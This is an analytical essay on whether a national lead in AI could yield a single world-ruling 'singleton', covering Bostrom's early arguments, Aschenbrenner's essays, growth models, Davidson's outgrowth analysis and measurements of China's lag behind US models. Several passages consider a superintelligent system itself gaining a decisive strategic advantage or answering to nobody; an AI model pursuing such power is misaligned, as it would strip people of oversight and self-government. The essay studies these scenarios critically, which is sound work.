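# Whether one country's technological lead in AI could make it the world's single ruling power

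## The argument from a growing lead to a single world power

Several writers on the future have argued that advanced technology could end the system of separate states and leave one power in charge of the world. In one version of the argument, that power is the United States, whose growing technological lead carries over into artificial intelligence (AI) far beyond human ability and gives it an advantage that no rival can undo. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the end state a "singleton". The argument began on an internet mailing list in the late 1990s, moved into academic philosophy, and since 2024 has appeared in writing on American policy towards China.

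### Terms

Superintelligence is an AI system, or a set of them, that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all fields of thought. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) used an early version of this definition that covered wisdom, scientific creativity and social skills. He wrote that a superintelligence could take the form of a large computer network, and he put the chance of superintelligence within 40 years at more than 50%.

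An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that progress speeds itself up. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one.

A decisive advantage (short for Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage") is enough superiority to achieve complete world domination, whether or not the holder uses it. A state that is stronger than any other but cannot dictate the main affairs of the rest has hegemony rather than a decisive advantage.

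*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligent machine that nobody can stop. The alternative is a multipolar world, with two or more independent powers at the top.

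### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. One country, the United States, leads in technology, and its lead is growing.
2. That lead carries over to superintelligence.
3. Superintelligent systems working together turn the lead into a decisive advantage before others catch up or intervene.
4. The holder uses the advantage to become the single top authority.

Therefore a singleton forms.

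Premise 1 is empirical, but checking it requires naming a technology and a measure. A country may lead in AI models but trail in electricity supply. A lead can be measured as a time lag, which is the number of months or years the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, or as a capability ratio, which is the leader's capability divided by the follower's at the same moment. One of these measures can stay constant while the other grows.

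Premise 2 is also empirical, but it is a forecast. It is true only if the country that leads in technology generally also comes to lead in AI and keeps that lead until superintelligence arrives. If a rival steals a finished model or finds a better method first, premise 2 fails, though premise 1 may still be true.

Most of the difficulty lies in premise 3. It requires the systems to cooperate, their joint work to produce enough power for world domination, and all of this to happen in time. The difficulty is partly conceptual, because "decisive" must be defined before any evidence can count for or against the premise. The rest is empirical and depends heavily on speed. If the leader's capability doubles every year and a follower is six months behind on the same path, the follower has about 70 percent of the leader's capability. If capability doubles every month, the same delay leaves the follower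 with one sixty-fourth. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents such a fast take-off as an exception to the usual pattern, in which being first matters much less. Its author doubts that the exception will arise with current AI methods, because computing power is often the limiting resource.

Premise 4 is a claim about motives and politics. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until 1949 and did not use it to take over the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* explains this partly by noting that bombing 20 Soviet cities would have been morally appalling and might have lacked public support. A state that could disarm every other country instantly, without deaths or damage, would not face those restraints.

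A country with a decisive advantage might still decline to rule the others. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a proposal in which the United States would outgrow other countries economically but credibly bind itself never to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The first three premises could then hold without a single ruling power, since other governments would go on taxing and ruling their own territory. It is difficult, however, to find a commitment that a country with such an advantage could not abandon later.

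The last step, from "single top authority" to "singleton", is almost entirely conceptual. The remaining question is whether the authority would last. An empire that ruled everyone for ten years and then broke up under a revolt would not have been a singleton, because it lacked the power to prevent threats to its supremacy.

The argument needs all four premises, and each can therefore fail while the others hold. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41 percent chance. The premises are not statistically independent, however, because slow progress in AI would directly weaken premise 3 and also give followers longer to overturn premise 2.

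### From a mailing list to policy writing

The Extropians were a group of futurists centred in California. Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000) described them as wanting to advance every technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments. In August 1997, on their mailing list, Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, debated much of what later became premise 3. The thread, *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, concerned defences against weapons made with nanotechnology, the construction of machines at the scale of molecules. Bostrom wrote of "the leading power" without naming a country.

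Bostrom thought it very likely that the first power with nanotechnology would gain world dominion. Mark Grant (1997) answered with two invented messages that made the same prediction, one dated 1937 about nuclear weapons and one dated 1337 about gunpowder. He argued that a balance of power soon follows whenever several groups can develop a technology. He allowed that nanotechnology might be different, because one group could already be strong enough to prevent competing research. Bostrom (1997) replied that this was one of his main reasons for the prediction. Another was that a stronger nanotechnology power could eliminate a weaker one and easily repair its own losses from the war.

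Grant's historical record counts against the argument, but, as he concedes, only where rivals had time to develop the technology. Bostrom disputed that they would have that time.

Bostrom had argued that the leader would "work like crazy to keep the lead", so if everyone worked equally hard, whoever started ahead should arrive first. One member of the list pointed out that followers would know at least roughly what works, and another objected that the trailing laboratories could pool their efforts. Two days later Bostrom added that knowing what works gives followers an advantage only over the leader's earlier position, and that they remain behind its current one. He also argued that as design cycles get shorter, a fixed gap in time becomes a larger gap in technology. He expected this to happen once machine intelligence began to develop, if not sooner.

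That is the closest early version of premises 2 and 3. It does not answer the pooling objection, because followers who share their work may also move faster than the leader. Bostrom had a separate reason to doubt that a balance of power would last, taken from the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler. The reason is that a situation can be unstable even when the two sides are evenly matched, as when two men hold guns to each other's heads.

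By the following year Bostrom was using the word "singleton". The economist Robin Hanson had invited comments on the "singularity", the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's idea that superhuman intelligence would bring a sudden break in history. Hanson's record of the discussion, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, includes two weeks of open debate on the Extropians list from 6 September 1998. On 8 September, in *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, Bostrom (1998) repeated his definition of a singleton as a power that faces no external competition. He then stated the "singleton thesis", that a permanent singleton will form "in the non-distant future".

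Searches of the list's archive have found no message from 1998 that starts from a growing American lead, so the numbered argument is a reconstruction. Its middle steps come from the 1997 exchanges, and its American starting point is closer to the policy writing of the 2020s.

The list's members continued to argue about speed, and in January 1999 Billy Brown described a scale from slow to fast advance. At the fast end, the leading power advances so quickly that no one else can threaten it. At the slow end, society has time to adapt. He placed a danger zone between the two, where governments may panic and misuse nanotechnology catastrophically. On this view, a lead that grows too slowly to be decisive could still be large enough to provoke a war.

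In a 2005 note, published in a philosophy journal in 2006, Bostrom made a weaker claim than the 1998 thesis. His "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He set no date, said only that a singleton might be permanently stable, and judged the hypothesis "more likely true than not". An agency with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could form a singleton by stopping others from catching up, but he also described other routes. States might come to support a singleton after a catastrophe, much as the League of Nations and the United Nations followed the two world wars. A moral code that rewards those who follow it might spread until everyone adopts it. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if every premise of the argument from a national lead were false.

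Carl Shulman (2011), of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI, applied the reasoning to nuclear-armed states. He argued that rivals only months behind might be many technological generations behind until they had their own intelligence explosions. He thought the leader was much more likely to be able to disarm them safely with a gap that large than with a gap of one generation. To consider whether one government could have an intelligence explosion months or years before the others, he looked at the history of nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers first tested their weapons in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The gaps of three to eight years between these tests are long compared with the months that might matter in an intelligence explosion. However, the Soviet test owed a great deal to espionage, which shows that a leader can lose part of its head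 start to spies.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. An argument map of the book, also titled *Superintelligence*, divides the crucial step into two claims, that the first superintelligence might obtain a decisive strategic advantage and that it would then be in a position to form a singleton. In this version, the AI system itself holds the advantage, whatever country built it. The argument also needs premise 4, because a system in a position to form a singleton might not form one.

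In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument to an American policy audience in a series of essays. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that AI at roughly human level would greatly accelerate AI research, that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year later, and that these systems would provide a decisive military advantage by speeding up every branch of science and technology.

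Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War as his historical model. An American-led coalition, whose military technology he estimated was 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war, although Iraq had about as many troops and tanks. He argued that billions of automated scientists could compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive as the coalition's. If the intelligence explosion is rapid, a lead of months might be enough. He expected the advantage to defeat even nuclear deterrents, with better sensors finding submarines, tiny drones sabotaging launchers, and robot factories building thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

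The Gulf War is good evidence that better technology can outweigh numbers, but much weaker evidence about China, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Aschenbrenner's claim about deterrents depends on weapons that nobody has built yet.

He also disagreed with premises 1 and 4 of the numbered argument. He thought the United States could easily lose its lead, since China might build power plants and data centres faster and steal the algorithms, or the finished models, from poorly guarded American laboratories. If an alliance of democracies won, he wanted it to use its advantage to offer its rivals a deal. The alliance would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return they would accept rules on safety and non-proliferation. This arrangement would resemble hegemony if the alliance kept its promise, but it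 would be close to a singleton if the alliance could enforce its rules on everyone indefinitely and revise them at will.

A more cautious form of the claim appears in a passage that John Clark (2025) reposted to an internet discussion group in March 2025. According to the passage, if China cannot get millions of advanced chips, only the United States and its allies will have the most capable models, at least for a time. That temporary lead might become a "durable advantage" because AI can help to make better AI. A durable advantage is much weaker than a decisive one, since a country can stay ahead for decades without being able to dominate the rest.

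### One agent or a group

The argument leaves open who or what would rule. In May 1998 Dan Clemmensen told the Extropians list that he saw no reason to expect a second superintelligence before the first had taken over the world. In *Re: Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, Paul asked whether Clemmensen meant a single entity with a single ego. In March 1999, *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* raised the possibility that the first to pass beyond human limits might be a small group bound by contract.

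Bostrom (1998) wrote in November, while he was still looking for a good definition, that a singleton "does not imply a unity of mind" and could have one mind or contain many independent ones. His later examples included a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic, and he noted that a singleton's members might pursue quite different goals, as the citizens of a liberal democracy do.

The question affects the premises as well as the conclusion. The leader in premises 1 and 2 is a country, but AI systems do the work in premise 3, and "the holder" in premise 4 could be either. For the United States to become the single power, the systems must treat it as their principal, the party on whose behalf they are meant to act. If they answer instead to a company or a handful of officials, that company or those officials hold the advantage. If they answer to nobody, the systems themselves hold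 it, and then it matters whether thousands of them would act as one. Aschenbrenner's alliance of democracies raises the same problem among states, because its members would have to agree on how to use the advantage before the alliance could act as a single power.

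## When a technological lead grows and when it only persists

A country can stay exactly one year ahead of a rival for decades while the difference in what the two can do becomes many times larger. Bostrom claimed in 1997 that a fixed gap in time becomes a larger gap in technology, but this is true only for some kinds of growth. The kind of growth matters for premise 3 because a lead that only persists will not become decisive by itself.

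### Three measures of a lead

A third measure of a lead, besides the time lag and the capability ratio, is the absolute gap, which is the leader's capability minus the follower's. The absolute gap can grow while the other two measures stay constant. Suppose two countries each double their computing power every year, and the leader starts with 2 units and the follower with 1. After three years they have 16 and 8. The absolute gap has grown from 1 unit to 8, but the leader still has twice as much computing power and the follower is still one year behind.

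If the countries add the same fixed amount each year instead of doubling, the ratio between their stocks falls. Suppose the leader starts with 20 units, the follower starts with 10, and each adds 10 a year. The follower stays one year and 10 units behind, but after ten years the stocks are 120 and 110, and the ratio has dropped from 2 to about 1.09.

Whether a lead could produce a single world power usually depends most on the ratio of the leader's strength to that of the other countries, because the leader would have to be many times as strong to overpower them. The time lag also matters because it limits how long the leader has to act.

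A ratio also depends on what one counts. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. A country with ten times its rival's computing power might therefore have a chess program only a fixed number of rating points better. Neither number measures how much more the country could do in a factory or a war.

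### Steady growth

Suppose the leader's capability grows at a constant rate g, so that at time t it is Y₀e^(gt), where Y₀ is its starting level. The follower is on the same path but L months behind, so its capability is Y₀e^(g(t − L)). The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is therefore e^(gL), which does not change over time.

The same ratio can be written as 2^(L/D), where L is the lag and D is the doubling time. If capability doubles every 7 months, a 7-month lag is a factor of 2. If it doubles every 4 months, a 7-month lag is a factor of about 3.4.

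Faster progress makes a given lag in time amount to a larger gap in capability, but it does not always make the lead grow. Suppose capability has been doubling every 7 months and the follower is 7 months behind, so the leader is twice as capable. The leader then discovers a method that cuts the doubling time to 4 months. If the follower makes the same discovery when it reaches the same point 7 months later, the ratio rises from 2 to 3.4 in the meantime and then stays there. If both countries speed up on the same day, perhaps because someone sells them both a new research tool, the ratio stays at 2 and the lag shrinks to 4 months. An observer who knows only that AI is advancing faster cannot tell which of these is happening.

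A lead can also grow without acceleration if the leader's growth rate stays higher than the follower's. Two countries might start level, with one doubling its capability every 6 months and the other every 8. After two years the faster country has twice as much capability and is 6 months ahead, and after four years it has four times as much and is a year ahead. For the lead to keep growing, something such as a chip shortage has to keep the follower slower, even though the follower can learn from what the leader has already done.

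### Accelerating growth

Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. The simplest case makes the growth rate proportional to size, so that Y grows by kY² per year. It follows that 1/Y falls by k every year, and therefore

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t).

The curve is a hyperbola. The table uses k = 0.05 for two countries that start at sizes 1 and 0.5.

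| Year | Leader | Follower | Capability ratio | Absolute gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 20 years |
| 10 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 1.33 | 20 years |
| 18 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 | 9.09 | 20 years |

The follower reaches size 1, where the leader began, in year 20. It trails the leader by 20 years at every other size too, because 1/Y falls at the same constant rate for both countries. But the leader reaches the steep part of the curve first, so by year 18 it is growing at 50 percent a year and the follower at about 4.5 percent. Bostrom's claim is correct for growth of this kind.

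The formula must fail before year 20, when the leader's denominator reaches zero and its size becomes infinite. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed long before that date. Thorstad cites a 2019 United Nations projection that the total will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

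In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. He treats the infinity in the formula as a sign that something the formula leaves out must take over before that point. A hyperbola can still describe part of the path well, just as an exponential curve often fits the early spread of something that later levels off.

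Ord says one missing factor is generation time, the time an AI system needs to produce its successor. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite by then, however large the improvements are. Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which computer speeds double after two years, then after one more year, then after half a year, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, because making a new generation of chips or training a new model takes time.

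A lead can still grow very quickly even if capability stays finite. Suppose each generation adds the square of its current capability. Starting from 1, capability grows to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. The leader's capability is first 2 times that of a follower exactly one generation behind, then 3, 7 and 43 times, though the time lag never changes. Ord warns that a faster feedback loop would widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, and make it more likely that the winner takes everything.

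Growth would also reach a limit at some point, and the ratio would then fall. If both countries in the table stop growing at size 10, the leader gets there in year 18 and the follower in year 38. The ratio peaks at 11 and returns to 1. The leader is far ahead for a time, but to stay ahead it must use that time to stop the follower or to take something the follower cannot get later.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

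Tom Davidson applied this mathematics to national economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson asked whether the leading country in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output, and so perhaps gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. He set aside the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this.

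He notes that the American economy is now about eight times the size of the British one, and that this ratio would hold if both grew at the same rate. He expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to include the automation of both mental and physical work. A country cannot quickly turn higher output into more human workers, but it could use that output to build more AI systems and robots. These would produce more output, which would pay for more of them. If this loop stays inside each country, the larger economy grows faster.

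Forethought illustrates the effect with a leader whose economy is 50 percent larger than a rival's. At 3 percent annual growth, that is a lead of about 14 years. If both follow the same accelerating path and output eventually doubles every two years, the leader is still 14 years ahead, but those years now contain seven doublings. The leader's economy would then be 128 times the size of the rival's and produce more than 99 percent of their combined output.

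Trade is the first difficulty. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries trade freely with one another, they form an economy three times as large, which by the same reasoning would pull ahead. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. With that share, it could do so even if it stopped trading with them. If a country with a smaller share refused to trade, that share would shrink towards zero, so it could not credibly threaten to refuse in order to get better terms.

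This threshold assumes that every country has equally good AI. If the leader's AI turns output into growth three times as effectively, so that its k is three times as large, the leader grows exactly as fast with 25 percent of world output as the rest of the world does with 75 percent. A technological lead could therefore lower the threshold, provided other countries did not acquire the same AI.

Davidson thinks the United States might pass half of world output in any case. He estimates that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The American share cannot rise eightfold from 25 percent, so he applies the factor to the ratio of American output to everyone else's. That ratio is now 1 to 3, and multiplying it by eight gives 8 to 3, or about 70 percent of world output. The same calculation raises China's share from 20 percent to two thirds.

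Britain's experience is a weak basis for that estimate. *Britain Was Too Small*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that the industrial revolution should be seen as an event in Western Europe as a whole. Britain started it but gained little relative to its neighbours, while the region gained more on the rest of the world. If AI spreads in the same way, a group of countries will gain, and the leader's own share may rise much less than eightfold.

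A group of countries could reach the threshold more easily. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, according to Davidson, and could outgrow the remaining countries by trading mainly with one another. But once an alliance had done this, some of its members could do the same to the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country would face less risk of this because its government could stop a breakaway.

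No country can make everything it needs, so breaking off trade would also be expensive. The United States would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, has learned over decades. Davidson considers a case in which every country's output falls to a third of its previous level. If the American economy began with more than half of the world's output, it would still have more than half, and if its output was doubling every year, it would soon make up the loss. He also thinks gradual separation is more likely than a sudden break. He worries more about diffusion, the spread of technology to followers, and concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent that spread.

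Davidson also considered whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a company has the only advanced AI for nine months and owns $1 trillion of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest, the company would have to double its capital every month, which would give it $512 trillion. Davidson expected capital to double in about a year just after AGI, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion. He later decided that the comparison should begin after AI had finished rapidly improving its own software, when robots might multiply faster. In an online discussion, *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he judged a company's success more plausible than before but said he would still bet against it.

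### The dispute over explosive growth

Whether any economy would accelerate like this is disputed. Davidson acknowledges in the essay that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. His own case for acceleration comes from an earlier report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021). The report defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the present rate.

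Recent history is evidence against accelerating growth, since output per person in the richest countries has grown steadily at about 2 percent a year for 150 years. But the longer-run data that Davidson used do show acceleration. The growth of total world output first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400, and 3 percent shortly after 1900. A hyperbola-like curve fitted to these data reaches infinity by 2047. The early figures are uncertain, and 2047 is no more reliable than the date predicted in 1960.

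According to Davidson, for most of history new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop broke around 1880, when families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier, and growth settled at a steady rate. AI systems that could replace human researchers and workers would restore the loop, because higher output could pay for more of them, and they would produce more ideas. Davidson judged explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". In a survey he examined, every expert thought it at least 90 percent likely that average growth per person up to 2100 would stay below 5 percent a year, but nobody had asked them about explosive growth directly or told them how AI might cause it.

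Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculated how strong the loop has to be for growth to sustain itself. The estimate they used for the American economy, which allows for ideas becoming harder to find, implies that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 25 percent. If doubling the stock of machines and AI workers also raises output by 60 percent, the two effects together double output, which is just enough. A larger response would make growth accelerate. Many economists would expect more than 60 percent, since a second copy of every factory and worker should roughly double production.

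Erdil and Besiroglu also show that output could grow by more than 30 percent a year without any new technology, if AI workers were cheap enough. They estimate that the computing hardware for one AI worker would cost about $15,000, assuming software as efficient as the human brain. At that price, an economy that saved a fifth of its output could add workers fast enough to sustain such growth. But the growth rate would be steady, so if the follower took the same path later, the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's would rise only until the follower was growing at the same rate. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and say that regulation and shortages of land and energy are among the things that could slow growth.

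Formal models still produce accelerating growth. In *Data-Driven Automation (2026)*, firms collect data as they produce, and the data allows them to automate more work. Data never wears out, so with enough investment in machines and data centres, output becomes infinite in finite time. This acceleration follows from the models' assumptions, and the models cannot establish the most important one, that AI will be able to replace people in nearly every task.

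An economist who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report thought 30 percent annual growth very unlikely and objected first to how Davidson read the historical record. The tenfold rise from 0.3 to 3 percent makes another tenfold rise look possible, but the early rate may have been close to zero, which would make that multiple almost meaningless. History clearly shows only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points. Sustained 30 percent growth would also make people roughly 700 times richer in 25 years, which seems implausible, but the same reasoning in 1600 would have made modern growth look impossible.

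The reviewer's main concern was bottlenecks. When a task becomes very cheap, it shrinks as a share of the economy, and work that has not improved makes up more of it. Farming once made up about half of American output, but it became far more productive and now makes up a couple of percent. Computing power has improved by more than 30 percent a year for decades, yet economic growth has not accelerated.

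How large the effect could be depends on how easily people can substitute one kind of work for another. The reviewer calculated that if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive and did nothing for the other half, income would rise by only 50 percent. With a somewhat higher but common estimate of substitutability, income would quadruple. If only the United States gained, its share of world output would rise from 25 percent to about 33 percent in the first case and about 57 percent in the second. These results fall on either side of Davidson's threshold, even without assuming accelerating growth. However, income would quadruple only once unless AI went on to improve the remaining tasks.

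Thorstad disputes the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period. He argues that this claim needs unusually strong evidence, which its defenders have not supplied. In one model of such growth, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad leaves aside weaker claims about the economy, which he thinks deserve serious consideration.

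One of his reasons for doubt is that discoveries become harder as researchers use up the easy ones. American drug approvals per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. Chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014 only because companies spent vastly more on research, while each unit of research effort became about eighteen times less productive. AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are themselves harder. Speeding up only part of a process also limits the gain. If AI makes nine tenths of a process instantaneous and leaves the last tenth unchanged, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Energy, materials and the laws of physics would eventually slow any explosion.

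These are good reasons to expect an explosion to end, but a lead might become very large first. Davidson's factor of 128 takes only seven doublings, far less than the many orders of magnitude of growth that Thorstad doubts. Thorstad's objections count against a national lead only if growth slows before the leader has completed those extra doublings.

### Feedback in AI research

Since 2025 economists have had some evidence from AI research itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI progress would accelerate without more human researchers or more computing power. The paper starts from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a developer needs less computing power to train a model of a given quality. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find still better algorithms. Progress accelerates if a 1 percent gain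 in efficiency makes further improvements arrive more than 1 percent faster. If they arrive exactly 1 percent faster, efficiency grows exponentially. If the effect is weaker, growth slows.

The same threshold determines whether a lead grows, persists or shrinks. If two laboratories with fixed resources follow the same path, one a constant time behind the other, then above the threshold the ratio between them grows, at the threshold it stays constant, and below the threshold it shrinks.

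Fully automating research might not accelerate progress, because new ideas could become harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the loop, measuring capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, that each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared.

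On that estimate the loop has about three fifths of the strength it needs, and it appears to be getting stronger. The estimate is uncertain because AI companies publish almost nothing about how much computing power they use to run AI for their own research, and the evidence on productivity is mostly self-reported. Reported gains range from 1.4 to 2 times in a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, to about 4 times in a report by the AI company Anthropic on one of its models. The start of an acceleration would also be hard to recognise. In the table above, the leader takes ten years to go from 5 to 10 percent growth, and over a short period that looks much like steady growth. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* treats this as a statistical problem, because the usual formula doesn't show how soon an observer could tell the two apart.

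An acceleration might also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which training a model requires two processes and AI improves only one of them. Progress is rapid at first, but the other process soon accounts for nearly all the cost, and the rapid growth ends. Shortages of data, chips or electricity could have the same effect. In a second feedback loop, better AI earns revenue that pays for more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues think the larger economic loops will be slower than the one inside the laboratories.

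Faster progress in AI laboratories might not speed up the rest of the economy at all. AI could become extremely good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the results quickly, but improve much more slowly at running a factory. A country's lead in AI research would then grow quickly while its share of world output barely changed. Davidson's route to dominance requires the faster growth to reach factories and robots too.

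## Whether the American lead is growing

China's best AI models have trailed America's by about seven months on average since 2023. Most estimates from 2026 fall between four and eight months, and together they show no steady rise or fall. Whether premise 1 holds depends on the measure, because American laboratories have many times the computing power of Chinese ones, but Chinese researchers write more of the influential papers in most fields of technology.

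### The time lag between the best models

Epoch AI estimates China's lag with the capability index described above. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag ranged from 4 to 14 months and averaged 7. The lag was longest early in this period, because no Chinese model passed OpenAI's GPT-4 until May 2024.

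At the end of 2025 no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI released in April of that year. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, has since done so. In scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, it has 151.6 points and o3 has 147.3. Its score is between those of GPT-5 (150.0), released in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released in November 2025, so it was between five and eight and a half months behind the American models when it came out.

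That range is wide because scores jump when companies release new models. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can match a trailing model to the next American model above or below it, or fit smooth trend lines and compare those. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. On its release date, Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, or about five months behind at that pace. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points, or between six and seven months. A change of a month or two between reports is therefore little evidence that the lead has grown or shrunk.

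Epoch puts the rise at 6 points a year for models that do not reason step by step before answering. A seven-month lag equals 3.5 points at that rate and about 8 at the faster rate. The faster rise has been steady since September 2024, so a constant lag has not increased the lead in points since then.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used nine sets of tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It scored each model's ability, accounting for the difficulty of each task, on a scale where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so if DeepSeek's model has an even chance at a task, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93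 percent of the time.

In DeepSeek's own results, the same model looked only about two months behind. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On one mathematics competition, the DeepSeek model scored 96 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 99. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, the DeepSeek model scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes its figure more credible than DeepSeek's. But CAISI isn't neutral, since it describes its work as part of an effort to secure American leadership in AI.

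Other official evidence also suggests that China is behind, but doesn't show whether the gap is growing. CAISI had found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan estimated that China was "several months or more" behind.

### Open-weight models and cybersecurity

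The gap between open-weight and closed models differs from the gap between China and the United States, though the two are easily confused. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its owner's computers. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to October 2025, the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall, and that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026.

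The gap between Chinese and American models differs from the gap between open-weight and closed models, although nearly all leading Chinese models are now open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Meta and OpenAI have also released open-weight models, and Alibaba has kept some of its models closed. In 2023 and 2024 the best open-weight models often came from Meta, which helps to explain why open-weight models were three months behind over a period in which Chinese models were seven months behind.

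The increase from three months to four is also small compared with the effect of changing the method. Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the data cannot rule out, at the 5 percent level, that it is as good as the older closed model. If the open-weight model must have a strictly higher score, the average for 2026 is six months. By contrast, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, said that the gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months, according to outside data.

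AISI has also measured the lag on cybersecurity tasks, which involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Both performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, so the American lead on these tasks shrank.

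In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a gap of six to seven months on its own cybersecurity index, where Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. A month earlier Epoch had found a gap of about seven months on a test using photographs of furniture assembly. Epoch and AISI use different tasks, so the October figure does not show that the lead grew again after July.

The two governments' institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. CAISI explains that the estimate is uncertain because it rests on one benchmark with 41 tasks. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison, according to TechInformed, so the public versions would be less useful to an attacker than these scores suggest.

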